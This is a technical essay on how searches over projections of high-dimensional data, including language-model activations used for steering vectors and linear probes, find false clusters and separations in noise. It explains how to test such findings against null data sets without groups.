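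The gap is this large because each point helps determine the line it is then projected onto. A point's squared length is about 4,096, and the point makes up one hundredth of its group's average, so its own contribution moves it 4,096/100/9 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations towards its group's side. The 100 points in A and the 100 in B move in opposite directions, which accounts for the whole gap of 9. An analyst would have to draw more than 10²⁵⁰ random lines to expect even half that gap.

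On 200 new points of noise with new random labels, the gap between the two group averages is zero on average, with a standard error of 0.14, along both the best random line and the line through the original group averages. Neither line separates the groups better than one chosen without looking at the data.

Real clusters make the gap along the line through the averages even larger, but noise accounts for most of it. With centres 6 standard deviations apart, the gap is about √(36 + 82) ≈ 10.9 in the original 200 points and about 3.3 in fresh points from the same clusters. A gap of 10.9 is good evidence that the labels mean something, provided the analyst compares it with the 9 that noise produces. An analyst who compares it with zero overstates the separation along that line by a factor of about three.

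Wei and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two samples of 50 points drawn from a single Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions. They fitted a line with a classifier similar to a support vector machine, and the samples looked well separated along it. The samples looked just as well separated after the researchers shuffled the labels and refitted the line. A freely chosen projection can also show patterns more extreme than two clean groups. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, proved that if p is at least n − 1, some projection of the data matches almost any two-dimensional picture.

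### The difference-of-means direction in language models

The difference-of-means direction is the line through two group averages. To find it in a language model, researchers collect activations for prompts that express a concept and for prompts that do not, then subtract one average from the other. They widely use the result to probe a model by checking where a new activation falls along the line, or to steer it by adding the vector to the activations while the model writes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes the subtraction as a widely used way to extract steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the difference-of-means direction with others in three models and found that steering works better along directions close to it, even though other directions probe better.

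Many researchers also measure how well the two sets of prompts separate along this line. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the discriminability index d′, which is the gap between the two averages on the line divided by the standard deviation within a group. The paper computes d′ from the same activations used to build the line. Its multiple-choice experiments use 300 pairs of training examples per behaviour, or 600 activations. One of its models has 4,096 dimensions, and randomly labelled noise with equal variance in every direction would give that model a d′ of about 2√(4,096/600) ≈ 5.2. For the experiments on longer answers, which use 128 pairs, the figure is about 8.

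These figures are too high for real activations. When data vary more in some directions than others, the gap in noise is about 2√(p*/n), where p* is the effective number of dimensions and replaces p. If p* were 100, 600 activations would give a gap of only 0.8. Matched pairs lower it further because two examples that share a prompt share much of their noise. How much of a reported d′ comes from noise therefore depends on the shape of the activations, which cannot be determined from the score alone.

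Hundia and colleagues use d′ only to rank a model's layers, and inflation that is similar across layers doesn't change the ranking, so d′ doesn't need to be unbiased. They then measured the effect of steering on 50 test examples that they hadn't used to build the vector or choose the layer. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement available from the best layer. So d′ does carry information about the model, but its value is not a reliable measure of the distance between two groups.

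A perfect classification score calls for the same caution. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) takes an AUC of 1.000 (the probability that a probe ranks a random example of the concept above a random counterexample) to mean that the model's internal state already encodes the distinction. But the coin-toss labels above also have an AUC of 1.000 along the line through their averages, so the score supports that reading only if it comes from prompts that were not used to fit the probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) follows this safer practice. It fits a probe for whether a model's input is a test on just 16 pairs of prompts, so few that round noise in 4,096 dimensions would show a gap of about 23, but it scores the probe on prompts from four other data sets.

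The bias shrinks with more data. For round noise in 4,096 dimensions, the gap along the difference-of-means line is about 0.9 with 20,000 points and 0.13 with a million. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely between random draws, whereas vectors built from 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99. Two draws from pure noise would agree only to the extent that they shared examples. The averages of the two sets of prompts must therefore really differ, although the sets could still overlap almost completely.

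### Choices that multiply the number of tries

In practice, an analyst rarely has a clear list of the B projections they tried. The number of tries is the product of many small decisions, most of which do not feel like a search.

The search over layers is usually the largest. Hundia and colleagues describe the ordinary procedure as a sweep over 22 layers and five steering strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour. They pick the run with the highest accuracy on 50 validation examples. If steering had no effect, so that every run had a true accuracy of 50%, and the runs were independent, the best run would still score about 68% on those examples on average. The runs are correlated, so the expected best score would be lower. Hundia and colleagues avoid this inflation by reporting accuracy on separate test examples.

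Researchers also choose a token position, since a model computes activations at every token of a text. For longer answers, Hundia and colleagues try three options: the last token before the answer begins, the last token of the answer, and the average over the answer. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes researchers choosing the final steering vector from candidates across layers and token positions.

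The wording of the prompts can also change the direction. Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from the same examples with seven types of prompt. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so at the low end two types of prompt gave nearly unrelated directions. No type clearly steered better than the others, so a researcher has no principled reason to choose one before seeing the results.

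These decisions alone give 22 × 3 × 7 = 462 directions. Many methods also start from a random seed, so an analyst who reruns one with five seeds and keeps the clearest plot has 2,310 tries. The analyst can also choose among three ways to score the plots (kurtosis, a clustering score or the fit of a mixture model) and nine numbers of clusters (two to ten), which brings the total to 62,370. An analyst who adjusts the settings until the plot looks right is searching among these combinations, even though nobody would run them all deliberately. If the tries were independent, the threshold for each would be about 0.0000008. Neighbouring layers and repeated seeds give similar results, so the effective number of tries is smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

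How the line is fitted is another choice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's (2026) master's thesis, reports separation along the difference-of-means line and along the directions from two standard classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, so a reader can see how much the choice matters.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows what happens when an analyst ignores such a grid. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and, without correcting for the number of brain regions they tested, found some that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The interpretability version passes 300 film-review sentences through an untrained, randomly initialized copy of BERT, an older language model, and tests every combination of layer and principal component for a correlation with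 whether the review is positive. Several combinations are significant at the 5% level. In a grid of, say, 12 layers by 10 components, about six should be significant by chance. The paper treats this as the easy case because correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations.

That correction requires the number of tests, which is easy to find when a program runs a grid from start to finish. No log records the plots that an analyst looked at for a few seconds and closed. Even the count from a complete log could be too small. An analyst who finds two clear groups in the third plot and stops has made three plots, but would have made a fourth and a fifth if the third had shown nothing. The chance of a false result depends on how many plots the analyst was prepared to make.

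## What can be found in noise when every direction is searched

An optimiser can turn the direction by any amount, so there is no number of tries B to put into √(2 log B). How clear the groups in noise can get depends instead on α = n/p, the number of points per dimension. When α is below 1, as it is for the table of 200 prompts and 4,096 columns (α ≈ 0.05), a full search through noise can produce almost any picture. Every projection of noise is close to a bell curve when α is in the hundreds.

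### Fewer points than dimensions

A direction in p dimensions is a list of p weights. Placing n points at chosen positions along it means solving n linear equations for those weights, one per point. If p is at least n, there are at least as many unknowns as equations, so a solution exists for any choice of positions, unless some point is a linear combination of the others. If only the positions relative to the average matter, there is one fewer equation, and p ≥ n − 1 is enough.

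The theorem of Pires and Branco from the previous section is the same result for scatterplots. They give a formula for a plane in which the data form any chosen arrangement of points, apart from a shift, stretch or skew, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. These distortions don't break up groups, since points that coincide beforehand still coincide afterwards. They computed a plane in which 400 photographs of faces, each with 10,304 pixels, formed an arbitrary arrangement. They also used the formula on measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue to separate the 22 normal samples from the 40 tumours, but it would have separated any other 22 samples just as well.

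Another theorem in the same paper shows why the data contribute so little to these pictures. Suppose an analyst rescales the data so that every direction in which the points vary has variance one, as Jones and Sibson recommend. If p ≥ n − 1, every point then lies at the same distance from the centre, and every pair of points is the same distance apart. For 200 prompts these distances are about 14 and 20, whatever the prompts are. Any two rescaled tables with 200 rows therefore differ only by a rotation, so a search over every direction finds the same best value of kurtosis, or of any other projection index, in both. For a given index, this best value depends only on n, so the analyst can't use it to tell activations from faces or noise.

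Outliers are just as easy to produce. For any chosen point, there is a direction along which that point stands alone and all the others coincide. Pires and Branco tested five published outlier-detection methods on the colon data. One of them, ROBPCA, which looks for projections that show outliers, flagged 10 of the 40 tumour samples. In 500 artificial data sets drawn from normal distributions with the same means and covariances, it flagged a median of 12 out of 40, although at the setting used it should have flagged about one. With only five genes, the median fell to 2.

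The range of pictures that projections can produce narrows gradually as p drops below n. Pires and Branco reduced the colon data to random subsets of between 60 and 10 genes and searched for the two-dimensional projection that best matched the picture with separate groups. The match was no longer perfect, but they could still see the separation with 10 genes, and they warned against interpreting patterns in projections unless n/p is large. If 62 samples of noise are randomly labelled as groups of 22 and 40, projecting them onto the best line separates the groups by about 4.4 standard deviations with 50 genes but only about 0.9 with 10. So the separation at 50 genes could be mostly noise, whereas the one at 10 genes is probably partly due to a real difference between the tissues.

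### How wide the false clusters can be

Linear algebra guarantees that the arrangement exists but not that it is large, because the squares of the weights must sum to one. In round noise with standard deviation one, the shortest list of weights that puts the points at positions a₁, …, aₙ has a squared length of about

(a₁² + … + aₙ²) / (p − n).

If this is less than one, the analyst can bring it up to one by adding a component at right angles to every data point, which doesn't move the projected points. If it is more than one, the analyst has to shrink the arrangement. The arrangement therefore fits at full size whenever the average squared position is at most (p − n)/n, or 1/α − 1.

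Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, used this construction to describe what a search can find in Gaussian noise as n and p grow together. Let μ₂ be the second moment of a distribution, which is the average squared position of its points. For α up to 1, they proved that

- some direction produces any given distribution with μ₂ ≤ 1/α − 1, and
- no direction produces a distribution with μ₂ > (1/√α + 1)².

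The second bound comes from the widest direction in the noise, along which the typical distance from the centre is 1 + √(p/n). If p/n grows without limit, both bounds go to infinity, and every distribution can be found in some projection of the noise.

For n = 200 and p = 4,096, the two limits are about 19.5 and 30.5. Two tight clusters of 100 points each, at +4.4 and −4.4, have a second moment of 19.5, so some projection of pure noise can show them. The gap of 8.8 is slightly less than the gap of 9 along the difference-of-means line for random labels. But the points on that line had a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and here the spread within each group is zero. The separation, measured in within-group standard deviations, therefore has no upper limit, and the excess kurtosis reaches its minimum of −2. There are roughly 10⁵⁹ ways to divide 200 prompts into two halves, and for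 any one the analyst chooses, some direction shows the two halves as two points. The same arithmetic allows a direction along which one chosen prompt lies 62 standard deviations from all the others.

Real activations are not Gaussian, but the result doesn't depend heavily on that assumption. Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023) report in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions* that Bickel and colleagues also proved a version for independent columns with other light-tailed distributions. That version guarantees a second moment of (1/√α − 1)², which is 12.4 for the table of prompts, enough for tight clusters at ±3.5.

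Bickel and colleagues found that even the least Gaussian projection of noise approaches a bell curve if the number of columns with non-zero weights is negligible compared with n. An analyst could apply this by allowing only projections that use a handful of neurons. But the theorem assumes a large n, and there are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose five columns out of 4,096, so with 200 prompts the best projection could still be far from Gaussian.

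### More points than dimensions

Diaconis and Freedman also studied the least Gaussian projection of Gaussian noise in their paper on typical projections. They proved that its distribution converges to a bell curve if n/p grows without limit, but not if n/p settles at a fixed number α. They measured the difference from a bell curve by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. For α above 1, Bickel and colleagues bounded this distance by C√(log α / α), where C is an unspecified constant.

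The bound still allows small false groups. With 20,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, an analyst can't choose where every point projects, but can do so for a small enough subset. For example, the analyst could pick any 400 prompts and find a direction that puts all of them at exactly +3. That direction doesn't depend on the other 19,600 prompts, so their projections form an ordinary bell curve. A histogram would show a sharp spike on one side, which an interpretability researcher could easily mistake for a rare feature active on 2% of prompts.

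Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, measured the distance from a bell curve differently and found an exact limit. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the points of one must move to form the other. Montanari and Zhou proved that, over all directions in Gaussian noise, the largest Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve is

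1/√α = √(p/n).

The projection that reaches this limit is a single bell curve with standard deviation 1 + 1/√α and no clusters. It lies along the direction in which the noise happens to vary most, which is essentially the first principal component. In the table of prompts, the limit is 4.5 and the widest bell curve has a standard deviation of 5.5, while the two tight clusters at ±4.4 have a Wasserstein distance of only about 3.7 from a standard bell curve. A large Wasserstein distance is therefore not a sign of groups, and an analyst who maximised it would just recover the first principal component.

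Montanari and Zhou also proved that tight clusters are impossible once α exceeds 1, again because the equations outnumber the weights. Putting every point exactly on one of a few positions takes n equations, and a direction has only p weights. A scatterplot has two directions and so 2p weights, and placing each point somewhere on a curve takes only one equation per point. A ring or any other smooth curve is therefore ruled out only when α exceeds 2, which in 4,096 dimensions means more than 8,192 points.

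Looser clusters can appear in noise at more points per dimension than tighter ones. For example, two equal, round clusters with centres 3 standard deviations apart show clearly as two humps in a histogram. This pair meets Montanari and Zhou's sufficient condition for appearing in noise up to about 6 points per dimension. It is also at least 0.15 from any standard bell curve in Wasserstein distance, so their exact limit on that distance excludes it above about 45 points per dimension. With a million independent points in 4,096 dimensions, the number of points per dimension, α, is 244 and the limit is 0.064, so no direction in noise shows two such clusters.

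### Separating random labels

A probe instead starts with fixed labels and only needs a direction that puts the two groups on opposite sides. In the 1960s, James Wendel and Thomas Cover showed that if n points in p dimensions have random labels, the probability that some plane through the origin separates the groups perfectly equals the probability that n − 1 coin tosses give fewer than p heads. This probability is exactly one half at n = 2p. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 8,192 points, and the probability drops from about 98% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400.

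The labels may also look well separated below this threshold. The classifier with the widest possible margin keeps every point at least a distance κ from the boundary, and for random labels κ is the solution of

E[(κ + Z)₊²] = 1/α,

where Z is a standard bell-curve variable and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Setting κ = 0 gives α = 2, which is Cover's threshold. For the table of 200 prompts, κ is 4.4, the position of the tight clusters found earlier. For 4,096 points, it is about 0.47. By the formula that Montanari and Zhou derive for the positions of the points, about 68% of them then pile up exactly on the two edges of the margin, and the rest trail off outside as the tails of a bell curve. A plot along this direction shows an empty strip about one standard deviation wide between two groups that the analyst assigned by coin toss.

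The warning about perfect training scores therefore applies to any linear probe with fewer than two examples per dimension. Hundia and colleagues used 600 activations from a model with 4,096 dimensions, or about 0.15 examples per dimension.

### Which false clusters an algorithm can find

A direction that exists may still be very hard to find. Finding one that separates random labels is easy because the problem is convex, so a computer can improve the direction step by step without getting stuck. Searching for unlabelled clusters is not convex, since moving a point towards one cluster can help or hurt depending on where the others are. A clustered projection of noise won't mislead the analyst if no practical search could find it.

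When there are few points per dimension, ordinary algorithms easily find false clusters. Dean Palejev generated 200 points of Gaussian noise in 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 dimensions, ran k-means with two clusters on each dataset, and projected the points onto the line through the two cluster means. The projected points appeared to form two clusters, and the separation grew with the number of dimensions.

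For larger α, *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) determines exactly what the best Lipschitz algorithms can achieve. An algorithm is Lipschitz here if a small change in the data changes the chosen direction by at most a fixed multiple of that change, where the multiple does not grow with n or p. Many of the gradient-based methods that people use for large optimisation problems are Lipschitz in this sense.

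Their proof reveals the data to the algorithm gradually and follows each projected point as it moves. The point starts at zero and takes small random steps until time 1. If its step size stays at 1, the final positions form a standard bell curve, which is what a direction chosen without looking at the data would give. By choosing the direction well, the algorithm can enlarge or shrink a point's steps depending on where the point is. In the simplest version of the problem, the algorithm has a budget that limits this adjustment at every moment:

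average of (step size − 1)² ≤ 1/α.

Lipschitz algorithms can produce exactly the distributions that some schedule of step sizes produces within the budget. In the full version, the algorithm can also push points in one direction, which uses the same budget.

If every step has size 1 + 1/√α, the schedule uses the whole budget and gives the wide bell curve from Montanari and Zhou's limit, so a search can find that projection. To make two clusters, the algorithm takes larger steps near the centre, so that points leave it quickly, and smaller steps further out, so that they stay there. For two equal clusters 3 standard deviations apart, one such schedule needs a budget of about 0.11, which is available up to about 9 points per dimension, or some 37,000 points of noise in 4,096 dimensions. Such clusters were previously known to exist only up to 6 points per dimension.

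The table collects these results for noise in 4,096 dimensions. The entry "unknown" marks the range between 9 and 45 points per dimension.

| Points, n | Points per dimension, α | Largest Wasserstein distance from a bell curve | Can a plane separate random labels? | Does some direction show two equal clusters 3 standard deviations apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 8,192 | 2 | 0.71 | Half the time | Yes |
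| 20,000 | 4.9 | 0.45 | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 24 | 0.20 | No | Unknown |
| 1,000,000 | 244 | 0.064 | No | No |

Huang and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the projections that suggest real structure are those outside the set their algorithms can produce from noise. This standard is more sensitive than Montanari and Zhou's limit, since an analyst doesn't have to dismiss a projection merely because something like it exists somewhere in noise. It suits an analyst who used a Lipschitz algorithm, because under the null model the probability that such an algorithm produces a projection outside the set shrinks exponentially as the data grow.

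The standard is weaker if the analyst used a method outside this class. Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, independently studied a related family of algorithms. They expect that no polynomial-time method does better, but they haven't proved it. In at least one neighbouring problem, where every weight must be +1 or −1 and every projected point must fall within a fixed distance of zero, a large range of settings has solutions that no known stable algorithm can find.

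The standard is also hard to apply, because for most shapes, checking whether a projection lies outside the set requires solving a control problem numerically. The theorem describes the limit of large n and p, so it is only a rough guide for 200 points.

### Counting the points and dimensions of real activations

All of these results assume independent points and isotropic noise. Language model activations break both assumptions, so the raw values of n and p can give the wrong α. Zhang and colleagues note that the theory doesn't yet cover columns that depend on one another or have different distributions.

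A dataset usually has fewer independent points than activations, because researchers often collect an activation at every token of a text, and tokens from the same document share a topic, a style and much of their context. Suppose a researcher has a million activations from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the data contain no groups, but all the tokens of a document share half of the variance in every direction. There are 1,000 document averages in 4,096 dimensions, or 0.24 per dimension, so some direction puts half of the documents at one point and half at another. If the total variance in each direction is 1, these points can be at ±1.24, and the tokens scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.71. The plot of a million activations then shows two clusters 3.5 standard deviations apart, which could not happen with a million independent points.

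If the shared part made up only a tenth of the variance, the same construction would leave a gap of 1.2 standard deviations, which is too small to see. The effective n is therefore between the number of documents and the number of tokens, depending on how similar the tokens within a document are.

When variances are unequal, directions with little variance hardly count toward p in a search that depends on the scale of the data, such as k-means or the difference-of-means line. For these searches, the smaller p* from the previous section limits how pronounced the false clusters can be.

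But a search that measures only the shape of a projection has no such protection. Rescaling the projected points changes neither their kurtosis nor their separation in units of the within-group standard deviation. Stretched Gaussian noise has the same set of shapes as round noise with the same number of columns, because every direction in one has a matching direction in the other with the same projection, up to scale. The raw p is therefore the right count, even if most of the variance lies in a few directions. Such a search may find clusters along a direction in which the activations barely vary, so it helps to report how much variance the chosen direction carries.

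Analysts can lower p by keeping only the first few principal components and searching within those. Pires and Branco tested five outlier methods, and the two that begin with this step flagged a median of 2 out of 40 samples in their artificial data, close to the expected 1. In round noise, the first k components behave, after rescaling, like noise with k columns, so the ratio that matters is n/k. With 200 prompts, keeping 25 components gives 8 points per dimension, which according to the limit theorems is still few enough for a search to find two clusters 3 standard deviations apart in pure noise. Keeping four components would raise the ratio to 50, but a faint real cluster would probably not show up in any of the four.

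## The case for testing the whole search against data without groups

A search can find clear groups in pure noise, and an analyst can measure how clear they get by running the same search on noise. If artificial data without groups regularly produce a best projection as good as the one from the real data, the real projection is weak evidence of groups. A computer can repeat the search hundreds of times, so the analyst doesn't need to know how many independent tries the search amounts to.

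### The procedure

1. Fix the list of projections, or the search algorithm and its number of restarts, and fix the projection index.
2. Run the search on the real data and record the best score.
3. Generate a null data set, which has the same numbers of points and dimensions as the real data but no groups.
4. Run the same search on the null data set and record its best score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then compute

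p = (1 + number of null best scores at least as large as the real one) / (number of null data sets + 1).

When a lower index is better, the analyst counts the null scores that are at least as low as the score from the real data. Suppose the analyst projects the 200 prompts onto 1,000 random lines and looks for the lowest excess kurtosis. The lowest is −0.80, about what two equal clusters 2.6 standard deviations apart would give. The analyst then runs the same search on 199 tables of round Gaussian noise. Roughly 10% of such searches reach −0.80 or lower, so a typical count is 19, and p = (1 + 19)/200 = 0.10. If the lowest kurtosis in the real data were −0.85, a typical count would be 3, and p would be 0.02.

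The added ones count the real data set as one of the 200. If the real data also have no groups, their best score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, so the chance of being among the ten best is exactly 5%. Without the ones, p could be zero, which no finite number of simulations can justify. *Post-clustering difference testing* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2022) adapts Phipson and Smyth's 2010 correction for this problem to its own simulated p-values. With the ones, the smallest possible p is 0.005 for 199 null data sets and 0.05 for 19.

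The analyst has to repeat every choice that depended on the data on each null data set, including the rescaling, the number of principal components and the layer. If the analyst tried two indices and kept the more impressive result, they have to compute both indices on each null data set and choose between them by the same rule.

The test works even if the search misses the best projection. Friedman warned in the discussion of Jones and Sibson's paper that random variation creates many minor peaks in the index, which trap simple optimisers. An optimiser that gets stuck on the real data will also get stuck on the null data, so the comparison is fair as long as the search uses the same number of restarts on both.

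### Why the ordinary p-value is too small

On a single line chosen in advance, Gaussian noise gives an excess kurtosis of −0.80 or lower about once in 10,000 tries. An analyst who uses this probability for the best of 1,000 lines reports p = 0.0001 instead of 0.10.

Bradford and colleagues drew a million Gaussian samples, and the most clustered one shows the same error on a larger scale. Its W, the fraction of variance left within the two groups, was 0.147. Their formula for a single sample of 50 points gives a p-value of about 0.000008. The formula is only approximate so far out in the tail, but it implies that about 8 in a million samples would be this extreme, so finding one is not surprising.

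Choosing the best projection inflates the index even when the data have only two columns. In *The tube method for the moment index in projection pursuit*, Kuriki and Takemura study Jones and Sibson's index, which is based on skewness and kurtosis. They rescale it so that, for a large Gaussian sample, its value on any one direction follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The index exceeds 5.99 with probability 5% on a direction chosen in advance, but by their formula it does so with probability 29% on the best direction in the plane.

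Choosing where to divide the points is also a search. Hivert and colleagues drew 200 points from one bell curve, split them into two clusters with a standard algorithm, and compared the clusters with a t-test, the usual test for a difference between two averages. Over 2,000 simulations, the p-values were much too small. If the algorithm cuts the bell curve in half, the t-statistic is about 19 and the p-value is below 10⁻⁴⁰. Rerunning the whole search on data sets without groups corrects for this too, because the algorithm also finds the best cut in each of them.

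### Corrections that count the tests

The Šidák correction is a slight variant of Bonferroni that sets the threshold for each test at 1 − 0.95^(1/B) rather than 0.05/B, where B is the number of projections. It is exact for independent tests. For B = 1,000, the threshold is 0.0000513 rather than 0.00005, so the choice between them rarely matters.

Both can be far too strict when projections resemble each other. If an analyst draws 1,000 random directions in a plane, the Bonferroni threshold for Kuriki and Takemura's index is 19.8. Their formula gives a correct threshold of about 10 for searching every direction in the plane. Searching the whole plane therefore requires about the same correction as seven independent tests. The best-score method accounts for this resemblance automatically, because projections of the null data resemble each other in the same way.

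In 4,096 dimensions random lines are nearly independent, so a Bonferroni correction isn't too strict, but it needs accurate p-values far out in the tail. If the analyst treats kurtosis as normally distributed with a standard error of 0.35, the threshold for 1,000 lines is about ±1.4. The highest kurtosis among 1,000 noise lines is typically about +1.7, so more than half of searches for high kurtosis would give a false alarm. In a search for two equal groups, the same threshold would miss two real clusters 4 standard deviations apart. The best scores from searching data without groups avoid both errors because they come from the actual distribution of the index.

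The false discovery rate is the expected share of false results among those reported. To keep it at or below 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the B p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no greater than 0.05 × (its rank)/B, and reports it and all those ranked before it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 projections show real groups, each with a p-value of 0.001. Benjamini–Hochberg finds all 50, along with about two or three false ones, while Bonferroni finds none of the 50.

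A 5% limit on false discoveries suits an analyst who wants a list of promising projections and can tolerate a few mistakes. The limit applies to the list as a whole and not to any one member, so the best-score test is more suitable for an analyst who wants to report only the clearest projection.

### Which data without groups?

The p-value depends on what the null data look like. A low value means the real data differ from the null data in some way that affects the index, but the difference may have nothing to do with groups.

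The simplest null dataset is isotropic Gaussian noise, which varies equally in every direction. A second is Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real data, so it is stretched in the same directions. A third shuffles each column of the real data independently, which preserves each column's distribution but removes any relation between columns.

A dataset of 1,000 points in ten columns, with variance one in every column and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of columns, could come from a single stretched Gaussian cloud or from two round clusters 6.3 standard deviations apart. The table gives the two-means index for both cases, which is W computed over all ten columns after k-means splits the points in two. Lower values suggest clearer groups.

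| Real data | Two-means index | Isotropic null | Shuffled columns | Gaussian null with same covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stretched cloud | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Two clusters | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

With the isotropic null or the shuffled columns, both data sets get the smallest possible p-value, although one is a single cloud. K-means cuts that cloud across its long axis, and these two nulls have no long axis to cut. Only the null with the same covariance as the data distinguishes the two data sets. Since activations vary much more along some directions than others, a test against an isotropic null would reject the null for almost any table of activations.

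Shuffling columns can also hide real groups. If two clusters differ in only one column, such as the activation of one neuron, shuffling that column doesn't change its two-humped distribution. The null data then contain the same clear split as the real data, so the test doesn't detect the groups.

A Gaussian null with the same covariance as the data doesn't account for heavy tails. Suppose the data form one round cloud, but a tenth of the points scatter three times as widely as the rest. The excess kurtosis is then about 5.3 along every line, apart from sampling error. A test of a search for high kurtosis would reject the Gaussian null even though every projection has one hump. Shuffling the values within each column also fails, because it spreads the wide values evenly among the points and makes random projections look Gaussian. The analyst could instead give each null point the length of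 a real point, or divide all the points by their lengths before the search.

Outliers can mislead the search even in Gaussian data. In the discussion of Jones and Sibson's paper, Iain Johnstone reported that Friedman's search with a moment index on such data repeatedly found a tidy cluster with one distant outlier. He explained that "each point is an outlier in its own projection". Among 100 Gaussian points in ten dimensions, a typical point lies about √10 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations from the centre along the line through itself, whereas the furthest of the others along that line typically lies at about 2.3. Removing the furthest points didn't solve the problem, and heavier tails make it worse. The best-score test allows for the Gaussian part of this effect, but an analyst looking for groups would do better with an index that outliers can't raise.

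J. C. Gower questioned the Gaussian null in the same discussion. He thought a uniform distribution was also fairly uninteresting, and perhaps any distribution with a single hump. Under a Gaussian null, a flat histogram can count as significant. Hivert and colleagues propose a test that avoids this by checking whether a variable has more than one hump. An analyst can use this kind of score as the projection index, but still has to rerun the search on null data, because the best of many noise projections can easily have two humps.

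For activations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a different kind of null, a copy of the network with randomised weights.

### From Friedman's index to SigClust

Friedman (1987), in *Exploratory Projection Pursuit*, introduced a new search algorithm with an index that is less sensitive to outliers. The index converts each projected point to its percentile under a Gaussian distribution, so that Gaussian data become uniform, and then uses a short series of polynomials to measure how far the result is from uniform. Hall, in *On Polynomial-Based Projection Indices for Exploratory Projection Pursuit*, showed that this type of index reliably finds the least Gaussian direction only if the data have extremely light tails.

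Jiayang Sun published a formula in 1991 for the p-value of the best direction on Friedman's index. Kuriki and Takemura later applied the same approach, called the tube method, to the skewness and kurtosis index. In a large Gaussian sample, the scores along all directions come from a single random vector, and each direction corresponds to a point on a curved surface. The best score is high when the random vector points close to some part of the surface, so the p-value depends on the volume of a tube around it. For two columns, the chance that the best index exceeds c² is about 2.34 · c · e^(−c²/2). The p-value for a direction chosen in advance is e^(−c²/2), so the search multiplies it by about 2.34c. The formula closely matched 10,000 simulations of the large-sample limit.

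A formula avoids simulation, but both formulas assume exactly Gaussian data and a number of columns that stays fixed as the number of points grows, so neither applies to the table of prompts. They also describe the true maximum over all directions, so the p-value will be too large if the optimiser doesn't reach that maximum.

K. V. Mardia suggested a test that needs no search. He pointed out that the same index, extended to all the columns at once, is a known test of whether the data as a whole are Gaussian. He saw no point in projection pursuit on data that pass this test. Fisher's measurements of iris flowers fail it, but a data set on cork trees passes. The test requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible with fewer points than columns.

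SigClust, which Yufeng Liu and colleagues published in 2008, is a best-score test for k-means designed for tables with more columns than rows. It defines a cluster as data from a single Gaussian with any covariance. It computes the two-means index of the real data, simulates many data sets from one Gaussian, runs k-means on each, and reports how often the simulated index is at least as low. Since rotating the data doesn't change the index, SigClust needs only the variances along the principal components, not their directions.

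Those variances are hard to estimate when there are fewer points than columns. With 200 points of noise that has equal variance in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space, all the sample variance falls on the 199 components that the points span. Each of these appears to have about 20 times its true variance, and the other 3,897 appear to have none. SigClust estimates a background noise level and raises every smaller variance to that level, which nearly doubles the total variance in this example. If the data also have one dominant direction, its share of the total variance is then too small in the simulated data, so the simulated clusters look too weak and the test rejects too often. Hanwen Huang, Liu and colleagues reported in 2015 that the original method could produce far too many false positives when a few variances are very large, and they proposed a better estimate.

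### Searches that are too flexible to test

Repeating the search on data without groups removes the selection bias, but the test can still miss real clusters. By Pires and Branco's theorem, when the number of variables p is at least n − 1, a search over every direction with an index that ignores scale finds the same best value in any table with n rows. All 199 null data sets then tie with the real one, so the p-value is (1 + 199)/200 = 1, even when the real clusters are very far apart.

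A narrower search can detect much fainter clusters. The best of 1,000 random lines would almost certainly miss two round clusters of 100 points each that are 6 standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions. But theory for large tables predicts that the points' positions along the first principal component correlate with the true groups at about 0.82, which gives an excess kurtosis of about −0.9. A single Gaussian cloud would produce a value that low less than once in 100,000 tries. The ordinary p-value is valid here because the analyst chose the direction by its variance, which doesn't measure the shape of the projection. In real activations, other sources of variance could push the clusters into a later component. The analyst would then have to test several components and repeat that search on the null data.

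The problem is also easier when the labels are known. Wei and colleagues test the gap by shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the line and the gap each time. For the clusters above, the shuffled gaps average about 9.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the real gap of about 10.9 would exceed the gaps from all 199 shuffles, for a p-value of 0.005.

### The share of random projections that show the groups

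The best score depends on how long the analyst searched, whereas drawing more random lines only gives a more precise estimate of the share that show groups. Bradford and colleagues use how often W is low on random lines to judge whether a data set is likely to show clusters.

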